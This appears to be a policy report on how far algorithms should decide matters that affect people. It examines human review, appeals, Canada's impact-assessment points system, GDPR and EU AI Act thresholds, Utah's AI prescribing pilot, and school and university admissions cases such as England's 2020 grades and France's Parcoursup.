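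If most appeals challenge correct decisions, review can add more mistakes than it corrects. With ten appeals against mistaken decisions and 270 against correct ones, Reviewer A would correct three mistakes and add 13 or 14, and even Reviewer B would correct only about as many as they added. In Psyche, Huq gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade a fallible official to raise low grades that their children deserved.

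Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because a student whose grade is too high has no reason to complain. If an algorithm favours rich schools, their students keep their inflated grades. Huq would therefore enforce the right to a well-calibrated decision through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, either of which can examine how errors are distributed across everyone.

Green adds that many people can't afford to appeal or don't know that they can. Yet twelve of the policies in Green's survey rely on a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision.

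Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, think individuals should have a right to challenge these decisions in addition to the general regulation that Huq favours. They classify schemes for such challenges in two ways. A scheme can set precise rules, such as a fixed deadline for a reply, or a looser standard, such as a reply within a reasonable time. It can also focus on procedure or give people substantive rights, which determine when a challenge should succeed. Precise rules are probably easier to use without a lawyer. A procedure without substantive rights may guarantee people an answer without giving them any grounds for winning their challenge.

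Audits and appeals can support each other. For example, an audit might miss an error that affects only amputees, but a single successful appeal could reveal it. The agency could then search for everyone affected by the same error and correct their cases, even if they never appealed. That would address much of Huq's worry that wealth determines who appeals, though it wouldn't help with errors in people's favour.

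### Justifying the algorithm first

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which starts with the agency's decision to use an algorithm at all. The agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable. Green would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with a higher standard of proof when more is at stake.

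If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decisions. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that plans to combine a human reviewer with an algorithm has to test the combination before using it. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. These would reveal something like Reviewer A's error rate before it harmed any claimant. An experiment lasting an afternoon can't detect whether reviewers' skills fade over two years, so the agency would also have to monitor overrides after the system went live.

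The public or an elected body then has to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it deals with errors that someone reviewing one file at a time can't see. But an agency has to show in advance that an algorithm works, while human decision-making is the default in the mixed cases and doesn't have to pass the same test. The meta-analysis found that people usually decide better with an algorithm's advice than without it, so a long approval process can keep claimants under the worse procedure. Lobel's demand that lawmakers compare the machine with the human it would replace is a sensible correction. An agency could run the same tests on its present procedure and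 publish both sets of results.

### Review for reasons and accountability

Human review can be worth having even if it doesn't reduce mistakes, because people have a claim to reasons and to an accountable decision-maker, and that claim doesn't depend wholly on accuracy. But Huq points out that European law doesn't settle whether "meaningful" review requires the reviewer to reconsider the whole decision or only to check that the procedure and the technology worked properly.

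For reason-giving, something in between seems best. The reviewer would read the file, hear what the person wants to add, and explain which facts about the person led to the result. The reviewer could overturn the output only for a reason they can state, such as a wrong record, a missing fact or a misapplied rule. This should keep s low, because a feeling that the machine must be wrong wouldn't be enough. If the reviewer can't find out why the system refused someone, the refusal should wait until somebody can give the real reason, and the reviewer shouldn't make up a plausible one.

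When a reviewer lets someone off a deserved penalty out of mercy, the formula counts this as changing a correct decision to a wrong one. An office that allows mercy should therefore treat it as a separate power from correcting errors, and record its use separately. Otherwise, reviewers who often show mercy will seem less accurate than they are.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for accountability, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and tracing means that its behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who signs the decision letter but has 90 seconds per file and a target to meet doesn't satisfy the second condition. Reviewers should answer only for how they handled the file, and the head of the agency for choosing the system and setting the workload, so that reviewers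 don't become the scapegoats Green describes.

People affected by such decisions seem to value human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more capable and benevolent than an algorithm alone, and those who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to think the process was fair. Two earlier experiments, in which the human only supervised the algorithm, found no significant difference.

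Participants in a vignette experiment have to believe what they read about the human's role, and people who get a refusal letter usually do too. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest that an office can win approval without doing much reviewing. This would be harder if offices had to publish how long their reviewers spend on each file, how often they overturn the algorithm's output, and on what grounds.

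## How can stakes and norms be turned into a level of automation?

The simplest way to combine stakes and norms is a four-cell grid. Each cell below has one example and a provisional level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The levels apply only to the choosing stage, because organisations can usually automate information gathering and analysis to a higher level.

| | Weak norms about who decides | Strong norms about who decides |
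|---|---|---|
| Not pivotal | Blocking a suspicious card payment: level 7, with a quick way to object | Marking a creative essay: level 4, so software may suggest a mark, but the teacher reads the essay and decides |
| Pivotal | Clearing an old criminal record: level 7 to approve, level 5 to refuse | Sentencing an offender: level 1, though software may help to gather and analyse the facts |

The level of automation is easy to set in two of the cells. If a bank wrongly blocks a payment, the customer loses a few minutes, and nobody expects a clerk to study the transaction first. A prison sentence can take away years of someone's freedom, and people expect a judge to choose it.

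The criteria conflict in the other two cells. A criminal record can determine whether someone gets a job or a flat, but where the law already fixes who qualifies to have a record cleared, few people mind which official checks the dates. The level of automation should therefore depend on accuracy. Software can clear every record that meets the conditions, but a person should approve each refusal, since someone wrongly refused may lose several jobs before finding out why.

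A wrong mark on the essay does little harm, but the student's claim to a human reader doesn't depend on how accurate the marking is. Students could give up that claim by agreeing to machine marking.

When stakes and norms suggest different levels of automation, norms should limit who makes the final decision, and stakes should determine how much evidence and checking the decision needs. A norm that is only a habit, or that mainly protects the people who already decide, shouldn't limit that choice for long.

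The grid is too coarse for an organisation with dozens of systems. Most decisions are neither trivial nor life-changing, and two officials could reasonably put the same mortgage decision in different cells. Governments and researchers have tried to be more precise, some with point scores and others with legal thresholds.

### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government has used a points system since 2019, when its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect. Before using an automated system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score assigns the system to one of four impact levels, which determines whether a human must make the final decision. These impact levels, numbered I to IV, measure risk and are separate from the ten levels of automation.

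According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when software only assists an officer, as when a CV-screening tool picks candidates for interview. Software is exempt if it applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18 set by regulation, but not if it applies a simple rule that officials based on their own judgement. This makes sense if the worry is about authority, because no legislator approved the officials' rule.

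In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department first answers 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |

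The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, the steps it takes to manage the risks, such as testing its data for bias. If it gets at least 80% of the 77 points available, it takes 15% off its risk score. Finally, it converts the result into a percentage of 169 to find the impact level.

| Impact level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
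|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Slight, brief and easy to reverse | The system may | An assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may | An assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and possibly ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

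The last three columns follow a November 2024 draft of the directive's latest amendment, which the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows alongside the older wording. Like the draft, the previous version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, required a human to make the final decision only at levels III and IV. The government adopted the amendment on 24 June 2025. The government's official summary, in *Progress on AI in government*, lists changes to transparency, senior officials' accountability and testing, but none to who makes the final decision.

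The draft does make the human's role more definite. At levels I and II, people must take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At levels III and IV, they must review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments must also record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. This is more useful than just counting overrides, because you can't tell good reviewers from bad ones by the count.

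### How good safeguards can remove the human

Suppose that a department's system gets 95 risk points. That is 95 / 169, or 56%, which puts it at level III, so a human has to make each final decision. The department then scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points. Since this is 80.5%, it can take 15% off its risk score:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 / 169 = 48%.

The system is now at level II, where no human has to make the decision. With 61 mitigation points, the department would have scored 79% and received no deduction. One point on a question about record-keeping, for example, could therefore determine whether a person or the system makes thousands of decisions. Any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 can drop from level III to level II in this way.

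The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance states that carrying out mitigation measures doesn't alter a project's impact level. This is consistent with the deduction for mitigation only because of timing. A department can't move down a level simply by carrying out the measures that level requires, because only a new assessment can change the level. But departments are supposed to complete a second assessment before the system goes live, and they can then report their new measures and claim the deduction.

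There is a case for giving some credit for safeguards, because if an appeal gets people their money back, mistakes do less harm on average and a higher level of automation is easier to justify. But many of the points are given for other things. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the questionnaire, the department got two mitigation points for having an appeal process, two for letting staff override the system, one for assessing the effects on privacy, and one for keeping the data off outside networks. The last two measures protect people's information but don't help anyone the software wrongly refuses. It is also odd that letting humans override a system should help a department reach a level where no human has to make the decision.

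### What the points measure

Data is worth up to 55 points, more than any other area, while the single question about the kind of decision is worth at most eight, so the score may not match the stakes. A system with the maximum for project, impact and decision would have 82 points, or 49%, which is still level II. In practice, a system that decides about people uses personal information, which would soon add the few points needed for level III. But a decision with hardly any effect on anyone could also reach level III, because the other four areas are worth up to 109 points, or 64%.

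The assessment by Employment and Social Development Canada shows how this works for a real project. Each year, the department gets about 300,000 requests to recalculate someone's unemployment benefit based on new information. It planned to have a learned model predict whether each old claim would go up, go down or stay the same, so that it could close the claims with no expected change and send the rest to officers. The system scored 30 points, including 18 for data and 9 for impact, and was at level I.

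The department judged that the stakes were not very high and that the effects would be brief and reversible. It also reported that the model identified unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, and that the worst mistake would be to close the claim of someone who was owed more. An officer would recalculate any claim that a claimant asked about, but claimants who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask. At level I, the rules at the time didn't require the department to tell claimants that it was using the system. The department's planned random manual checks are a better safeguard because they don't depend on the claimant noticing a mistake.

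Departments assess their own projects, and under the instructions, they choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never studied whether its mistakes are reversible can therefore score lower than one that has found they aren't. Cen and Raghavan's presumption instead requires more caution when the decision-maker is less certain. Assigning the highest score to unknown answers would give departments a reason to find out.

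Norms affect the score only slightly. In the older questionnaire, departments had to state whether the system would make judgements that need discretion, whether it needed new policy authority, and whether it would affect people's dignity. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early account of the tool, says of the question about discretion, "We care about this a lot". But no question in that version covered whether people expect a human to make the decision.

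Canada makes several norms requirements instead of including them in the score. Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision, and from level II upwards they must explain each refusal to the person concerned. This is a sensible way to handle norms that an automated decision can respect, but it works less well if a tool's rules are secret. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), assessed a workflow tool at level II and noted that it might not disclose the tool's rules, to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

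Norms about authority and mercy are poorly suited to a points system. If only a jury may convict, excellent data shouldn't make up for replacing the jury.

### A scoring sheet for designers

The same problem affects a simpler tool from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons and colleagues turned factors from the research literature into a scoring sheet with 18 criteria, which designers can use before they build anything. An answer gets 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a human involved, and 4 if it favours collaboration, in which the person and the machine go back and forth and adapt to each other. The researchers gave high stakes more weight than complexity and added up the scores. The sheet has separate questions for this report's two criteria, one on high stakes and one on "social or ethical reasons" for a human decision.

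Irons and colleagues tried the sheet on nine tasks from three kinds of scientific work: growing protein crystals, identifying genes and digitising collections of specimens. They answered "no" to the question about social or ethical reasons every time, so the trial didn't test how well the sheet handles norms. They marked photographing specimens as high-stakes, but it got the lowest total, 16, and was the only task they would automate fully. The other eight scored between 24 and 35.

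That may be the right answer for photography, which is routine and easy to describe to a machine. But sentencing could also get a low total in a court with clear guidelines and many similar cases, even if the designers answered "yes" to both the stakes and the norms questions. A better sheet would let certain answers cap the level of automation, whatever the total.

Scores also depend on who fills in the form. Two researchers assessed each task, and they gave opposite answers about 20% of the time. In another 15% of cases, one chose "medium" and the other "low" or "high". They settled the opposite answers by discussion and averaged the smaller differences. An official who fills in the form alone would not see such disagreements, so it would be worth having two people complete it separately when a decision is pivotal.

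### Legal thresholds

A threshold rule checks whether a decision meets the conditions for a legal duty, instead of adding up factors. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that are solely automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Sourcepoint, a privacy software company, explains that such decisions are unlawful unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or another law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

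The second condition tests the stakes, but its threshold is much lower than that for a pivotal decision, since a refused loan can meet it. The first condition encourages the token approvals that Green describes. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, also points out that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions.

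The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the person asked how SCHUFA calculated the score, the bureau gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the bureau could deny having decided anything.

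The judgment treats analysis as a decision when the choice nearly always follows from it. This also best describes what happened to the applicant in 250th place in the hiring example, whose application nobody read. But the judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". If a lender refuses 98% of people with low scores, it clearly draws strongly on the score. If it refuses 60%, it may be using the score as one fact among several, or it may be following the score without question, with a cut-off that refuses fewer people. A court would need to see how often the lender reaches different results for people with the same score, and why.

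The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps both conditions, but an organisation whose decision meets them no longer needs consent, a contract or specific legal authority, unless the decision uses especially sensitive information such as health data. Instead, the organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. British courts also don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because it dates from after Brexit.

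On the ten-level scale, British law now lets organisations make many significant decisions at level 7, with human involvement coming afterwards. That is reasonable when a company refuses someone a phone contract, because it can reverse the refusal the next day. It is harder to defend when an appeal comes too late to undo the harm, as when an employer has already filled the post. The Act has no separate test for whether a decision is reversible. Adding one would let Parliament keep the new freedom for most decisions and require human approval beforehand for those that can't be reversed.

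### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold by a system's purpose, whether or not a human is involved. It bans a few uses, including certain kinds of crime prediction, and lists others as high-risk. The high-risk uses include admission to schools and universities, hiring and dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

With a list, unlike a general test of effects, legislators can take account of norms by adding a field where people expect human judgement, even if the individual decisions are small. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly recommended considering rules for each sector because different values are at stake in each. The disadvantage is that a list treats very different decisions alike. Marking a school exercise and deciding who gets into medical school are both on it.

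The Act exempts a listed system from these duties if it only does preparatory or narrow procedural work and doesn't materially influence the decision. But a system is never exempt if it profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or performance at work. A program that checks whether an application form is complete could therefore be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants could not.

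The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

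A hiring system could meet the AI Act's oversight duty at level 7, with staff who watch the results and can intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit the same decision because it lacks meaningful human involvement. Employers have to satisfy both laws, so they can't rely on the AI Act alone to determine how automated a decision may be.

Under the original AI Act, the duties for these listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so when they bind a particular employer or university depends on the outcome of that proposal.

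In its checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends making oversight proportionate to the risk instead of starting it at a threshold, with more formal and robust processes for high-risk uses and lighter ones for the rest. A small difference in risk then doesn't determine whether a decision gets oversight, but a claimant has less to rely on in court than with a fixed threshold. A law can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum level of oversight for pivotal decisions and letting organisations adjust the checks above it.

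### Raising the level with experience

All these schemes set the level of automation largely before anyone knows how well the system will work on real cases. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which the level rises as the system treats more patients. The pilot's app, from Nolla Health, analyses photographs of a patient's face, takes a medical history and prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit.

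Prescribing acne medication belongs in the cell of the grid with low stakes and strong norms. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the app can choose only from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. The norms are strong because people expect a prescription to come from a clinician, and the law normally requires it. Utah had to waive that requirement for the pilot.

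| Patients | What a physician does | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 5 |
| Next 400 | Reviews each prescription afterwards, once a week | 7 |
| After that | Checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month | Between 7 and 8 |

These stages follow HealthDay's account. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, puts the second stage at about 500 patients.

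The first stage provides limited evidence of safety. Even if physicians found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would still have a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without a mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients with no harmful prescriptions, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for dry skin, but a drug that could kill one patient in 200 would need a far longer first stage. Fadul told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases in advance, which provides additional evidence.

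The last stage detects common problems well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the app issues 2,000 prescriptions in a month and four are harmful. A random check of 10% would miss all four about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The state partly addresses this by requiring Nolla to report any patient harm within 24 hours. Patients also have weekly check-ins, and the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. Neither measure would reliably catch a patient with a different skin disease that the cream temporarily improves.

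According to Cybernews, Nolla also has to report how often its reviewing physicians agree with the app. Automation bias could inflate that figure unless the physicians choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

Utah treated the norm about who may prescribe partly as a question of authority. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't relax a rule alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That hadn't been enough to satisfy the state's medical licensing board in an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renewed prescriptions that doctors had already written. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). HealthDay reports that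 the board objected to not being consulted, and that the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs.

Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. This gives the profession a say in how the norm changes, although the head of the American Medical Association still thinks that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own. The pilot handles accountability less well, because each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. A patient who is harmed may reasonably assume that the clinician chose the drug, and the clinician may reasonably object to taking the blame. It would be more honest to name the company as the prescriber and the clinician as the reviewer, and to say whether the review has taken place.

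Raising the level of automation after a fixed number of patients is simple, but it would be better to require good results as well. Two other companies in Utah's programme, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight, so somebody has to look at the evidence first. A plan should also set conditions for lowering the level. Utah could, for example, require physicians to approve every prescription again if they disagree with more than 2% of the prescriptions in a month's sample. It could do the same as soon as the company changes the model, since the first 500 patients are evidence only about the version that treated them.

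## How much should an algorithm decide in school and university admissions?

Most people apply to university once, at about 18, in an annual round. Virginia Tech, a large public university in the United States, had a record 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places in 2025 (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). Applicants it rejects can try again a year later, but most take a place elsewhere, and where they go can affect their work and friendships for decades. Economists disagree about the effect on earnings, because people who nearly got into a famous university tend to do well anyway.

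A single refusal matters less to people who can apply widely. CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) mentions an American student who applied to 22 universities. A refusal matters more when one set of exam grades counts at every university, as in England, or when one national system allocates most of the places, as in France.

Several norms govern admission, and they conflict. Places should go to applicants on merit. Someone should consider each applicant as a person, with a history that grades may not show. Applicants from different schools and families should get equal treatment. A university may also choose its own members, within the law. An exam cut-off serves merit and equal treatment but makes no allowance for an applicant who was ill during the exams. An admissions reader can consider the person and allow for the illness, but another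 reader might allow more or less for it, which makes treatment less equal. A lottery treats all applicants equally but takes no account of merit.

### England's calculated grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. English universities usually make offers that depend on A-levels, the exams pupils take at 18, so pupils still needed grades. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have got and for a ranking of pupils in each subject.

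The teachers' grades were generous. Using them would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using their grades would have penalised pupils with cautious teachers. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but replaced their grades with calculated ones, except in small classes.

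The calculation predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, then handed them out in rank order. For each grade, the predicted share of pupils with that grade or better was

P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share among the school's pupils in recent years, q is the share expected nationally from pupils with the same earlier exam results as this year's class, and p is the same figure as q for the school's past classes. The difference q − p shows whether this year's class is stronger. The term r measures how many pupils have earlier results on record, and the adjustment counts for less when many have none.

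In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had got an A*. Based on earlier exam results, 6.5% of this year's class were predicted to get one, compared with 5.2% of the past pupils. Ofqual multiplied the difference by 0.89, the share of pupils whose earlier results were available, and added it to 6.7% to get about 7.9%. In a class of 35, that meant three A*s, which went to the three pupils the teachers had ranked highest. The same calculation for the other grades gave the lowest-ranked pupil a U, a fail, whatever grade the teachers had predicted. The exam boards then adjusted these provisional grades to fit national predictions.

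Ofqual stressed that a pupil's own earlier results didn't determine their grade, because those results counted only towards the prediction for the class. But this meant that an outstanding pupil at a school with no recent A*s would have found it hard to get one. Schools also got no credit for a record of improvement, since Ofqual had decided that allowing for such trends risked unfairness.

The calculation lowered about 281,000 (39.1%) of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted. Most of these fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more, and only about 2% rose. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But an applicant who needs an A can lose their place by getting a B, so being within one grade is a loose standard for such an important decision. Pupils could sit exams that autumn, but most courses had begun by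 then.

Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in classes of fewer than about 15, and relied on them in the smallest, because past results predict little about a class of four. Those grades were generous, so pupils in small classes tended to do well. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size probably explains part of that gap, since the colleges tend to teach larger groups. In its own analysis, Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

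Pupils received their grades on 13 August and protested in the streets. Four days later the authorities abandoned the calculation, as a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

This suggests that the public preferred a fairer procedure to a more accurate one, but self-interest also explains the protests, since nobody's grade could fall as a result. The content of the complaint is better evidence that a norm was at stake. A grade should show what a pupil can do, and these grades depended heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had performed. The same objection would have applied to a more accurate formula of the same kind.

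### France's automated allocation and its replacement

France automated the allocation of places. From 2011, a national system called Admission Post-Bac (APB) let applicants list up to 24 courses in order of preference. Selective courses ranked their own applicants. Most ordinary university courses could not choose their students, so when a course had too many applicants, software ranked them by home district, then by how high they had placed the course on their list, then by family situation, and broke ties at random. A second program then made the offers.

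In August 2017 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, found in its *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) that software alone decided who got onto the non-selective university courses. Universities had no control over the result, and applicants who missed out had no other way in. When people complained, the ministry told them that the course was full and cited the legal criteria, without mentioning an algorithm or looking at their case again. French law already prohibited fully automated decisions of this kind, as Article 22 of the GDPR would from the following year. The CNIL gave the ministry three months to provide human intervention that could take applicants' comments into account.

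Café pédagogique, a French education news site, replied that the whole point of APB was to keep places out of the reach of human arrangements. The reply has some merit, because a reviewer could have corrected a wrong address but would have had little to reconsider when applicants had lost a random draw. A human could have helped most of those applicants only by applying a different rule. The minister did promise to end the lottery.

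In 2018, Parcoursup replaced APB as France's platform for higher education admissions. Each course now has a committee that ranks its applicants. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said it had designed the new law to require human intervention. AEF info (2020) reports that an official at CNIL, the French data protection authority, agreed in 2019 that the committees preserved human intervention, and said that universities' own processing therefore must not be fully automated.

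It is less clear how many applications anyone reads. Senator Sophie Joissains argued in Le Monde (2018) that teachers would seriously examine only a minority, because they could not physically sort them all by hand. The Assemblée's law committee feared that local algorithms would decide alone, but the government replied that this fear was not based on any knowledge of how the admissions committees worked.

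Suppose a committee with 5,000 applications chooses a weight for each school subject, uses a spreadsheet to rank everyone, and reads the 200 files nearest the cut-off. This would be much like an exam cut-off, and just as defensible, if applicants could see the rule. But French law let admissions committees keep their deliberations secret. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted the secrecy but required each institution, after the admissions round, to publish its criteria and state how far it had used algorithms. Applicants can therefore check what kind of rule was used, but only afterwards.

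Parcoursup also stopped asking applicants to rank their choices, so software can no longer match them all in one step to the best course available to each. Instead, applicants hold offers while others wait for them to decide. This made the last stage of admission more manual, although the CNIL had objected to software ranking the applicants. It had found no such breach in APB's selective courses, where institutions ranked the applicants and software only made the offers.

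### A fully automated match that people accept

Software can make offers fairly if it has acceptable rankings to work from. The standard method is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. New York and Boston use it to assign pupils to public schools. Families rank the schools, and each school has an order of priority among applicants, based for instance on distance or on whether a brother or sister already attends. The procedure then has four steps:

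1. Each pupil applies to their first choice.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list, and the schools compare the new applicants with those they are holding.
4. When there are no more rejections to deal with, the provisional places become final.

In a hypothetical example, three pupils apply to three schools with one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer North, then South, then East. Chloe prefers South, then North, then East. North gives priority to Ben, then Chloe, then Ana, while South gives priority to Ana, then Chloe, then Ben. East will take anyone.

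| Round | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to North, Chloe to South | North holds Ben and rejects Ana; South holds Chloe |
| 2 | Ana to South | South holds Ana and rejects Chloe |
| 3 | Chloe to North | North keeps Ben and rejects Chloe |
| 4 | Chloe to East | East holds Chloe, and the match is final |

Chloe would rather be at either of the other schools, but both places went to pupils with higher priority there. Ana lost nothing by listing North first. If South had permanently given Chloe its place in the first round, Ana would have ended up at East and would have regretted listing the schools honestly. Under deferred acceptance, no pupil can do better by lying about their preferences.

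The match is near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since no official approves individual places. People reasonably tolerate this because the rule is public, families supply the preferences, and an accountable public body sets the priorities. A refused family can also get a true and complete reason, for example, that everyone South admitted lives closer. Having a clerk work through the lists by hand would only add mistakes. Parents do argue about these systems, but mostly about the priorities, such as whether a school may select by grades.

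England's calculation also had a public formula and human rankings, so those features can't be enough. The difference is in what each system handed out. School places are limited, so a family can understand being told that a school is full, even if they dislike it. Ofqual used predictions to limit the number of A*s at each school, and it makes little sense to tell a pupil that their school has none left.

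Deferred acceptance also passes on any fault in the priorities it receives. If a university used a learned model to rank its applicants, the matching would work just as well, and applicants could object to the ranking rather than to the matching.

### Models that read applications

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a model called GRADE to help review PhD applications in 2013. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen trained it on the department's past admissions decisions. It estimated how likely the admissions committee was to accept each new applicant, so that staff could spend most of their time on borderline cases. A person still looked at every application, and the developers reported that total reading time fell by at least 74%.

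GRADE was built to predict the committee's own decisions. If the committee had undervalued applicants from little-known universities, the model would have learned to do the same, and those predictions would have been counted as accurate. Critics raised this problem, but the university said it had dropped the system by the end of 2020 because it was hard to maintain. Georgia Tech has also experimented with using machine learning to replicate admissions decisions, according to the USC Rossier School of Education.

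Newer systems mostly score one part of the application. Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays, and until 2025 two people scored each one. Now one person and an AI model do, according to the university's *FAQs* (2025). If their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Under the old system, a third person read it only if the first two scores differed by more than four points. Staff make all the admissions decisions, and the university says it uses the AI only to confirm the human reader's score.

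The university told Gecker that the system would save at least 8,000 hours. Reading all of the roughly 230,000 essays once, at two minutes each, takes about 7,700 hours, so the estimate seems to leave no time for a second person to read the essays that need it.

This arrangement reverses the usual form of human review, because a machine checks a person. One advantage is that somebody reads every essay. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, also says the AI doesn't get tired or have bad days. But a consistent checker is useful only if it notices the mistakes people make. The FAQs say that researchers tested the model rigorously for accuracy and fairness, but don't give an agreement rate.

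Research on coursework gives some idea of that rate. *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), from the business school accreditor AACSB, compared AI and human scores in five disciplines. Its main measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, penalises a gap of three levels much more than a gap of one. The AI agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, or better.

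Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) got less reassuring results in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. Agreement varied widely with the model, the instructions and the university, and no combination of model and instructions worked best at every university. Every model gave the weakest work marks that were too high and the strongest work marks that were too low. They conclude that a test at one institution overstates how ready a system is for use, so Virginia Tech's model would need new tests before another university adopted it.

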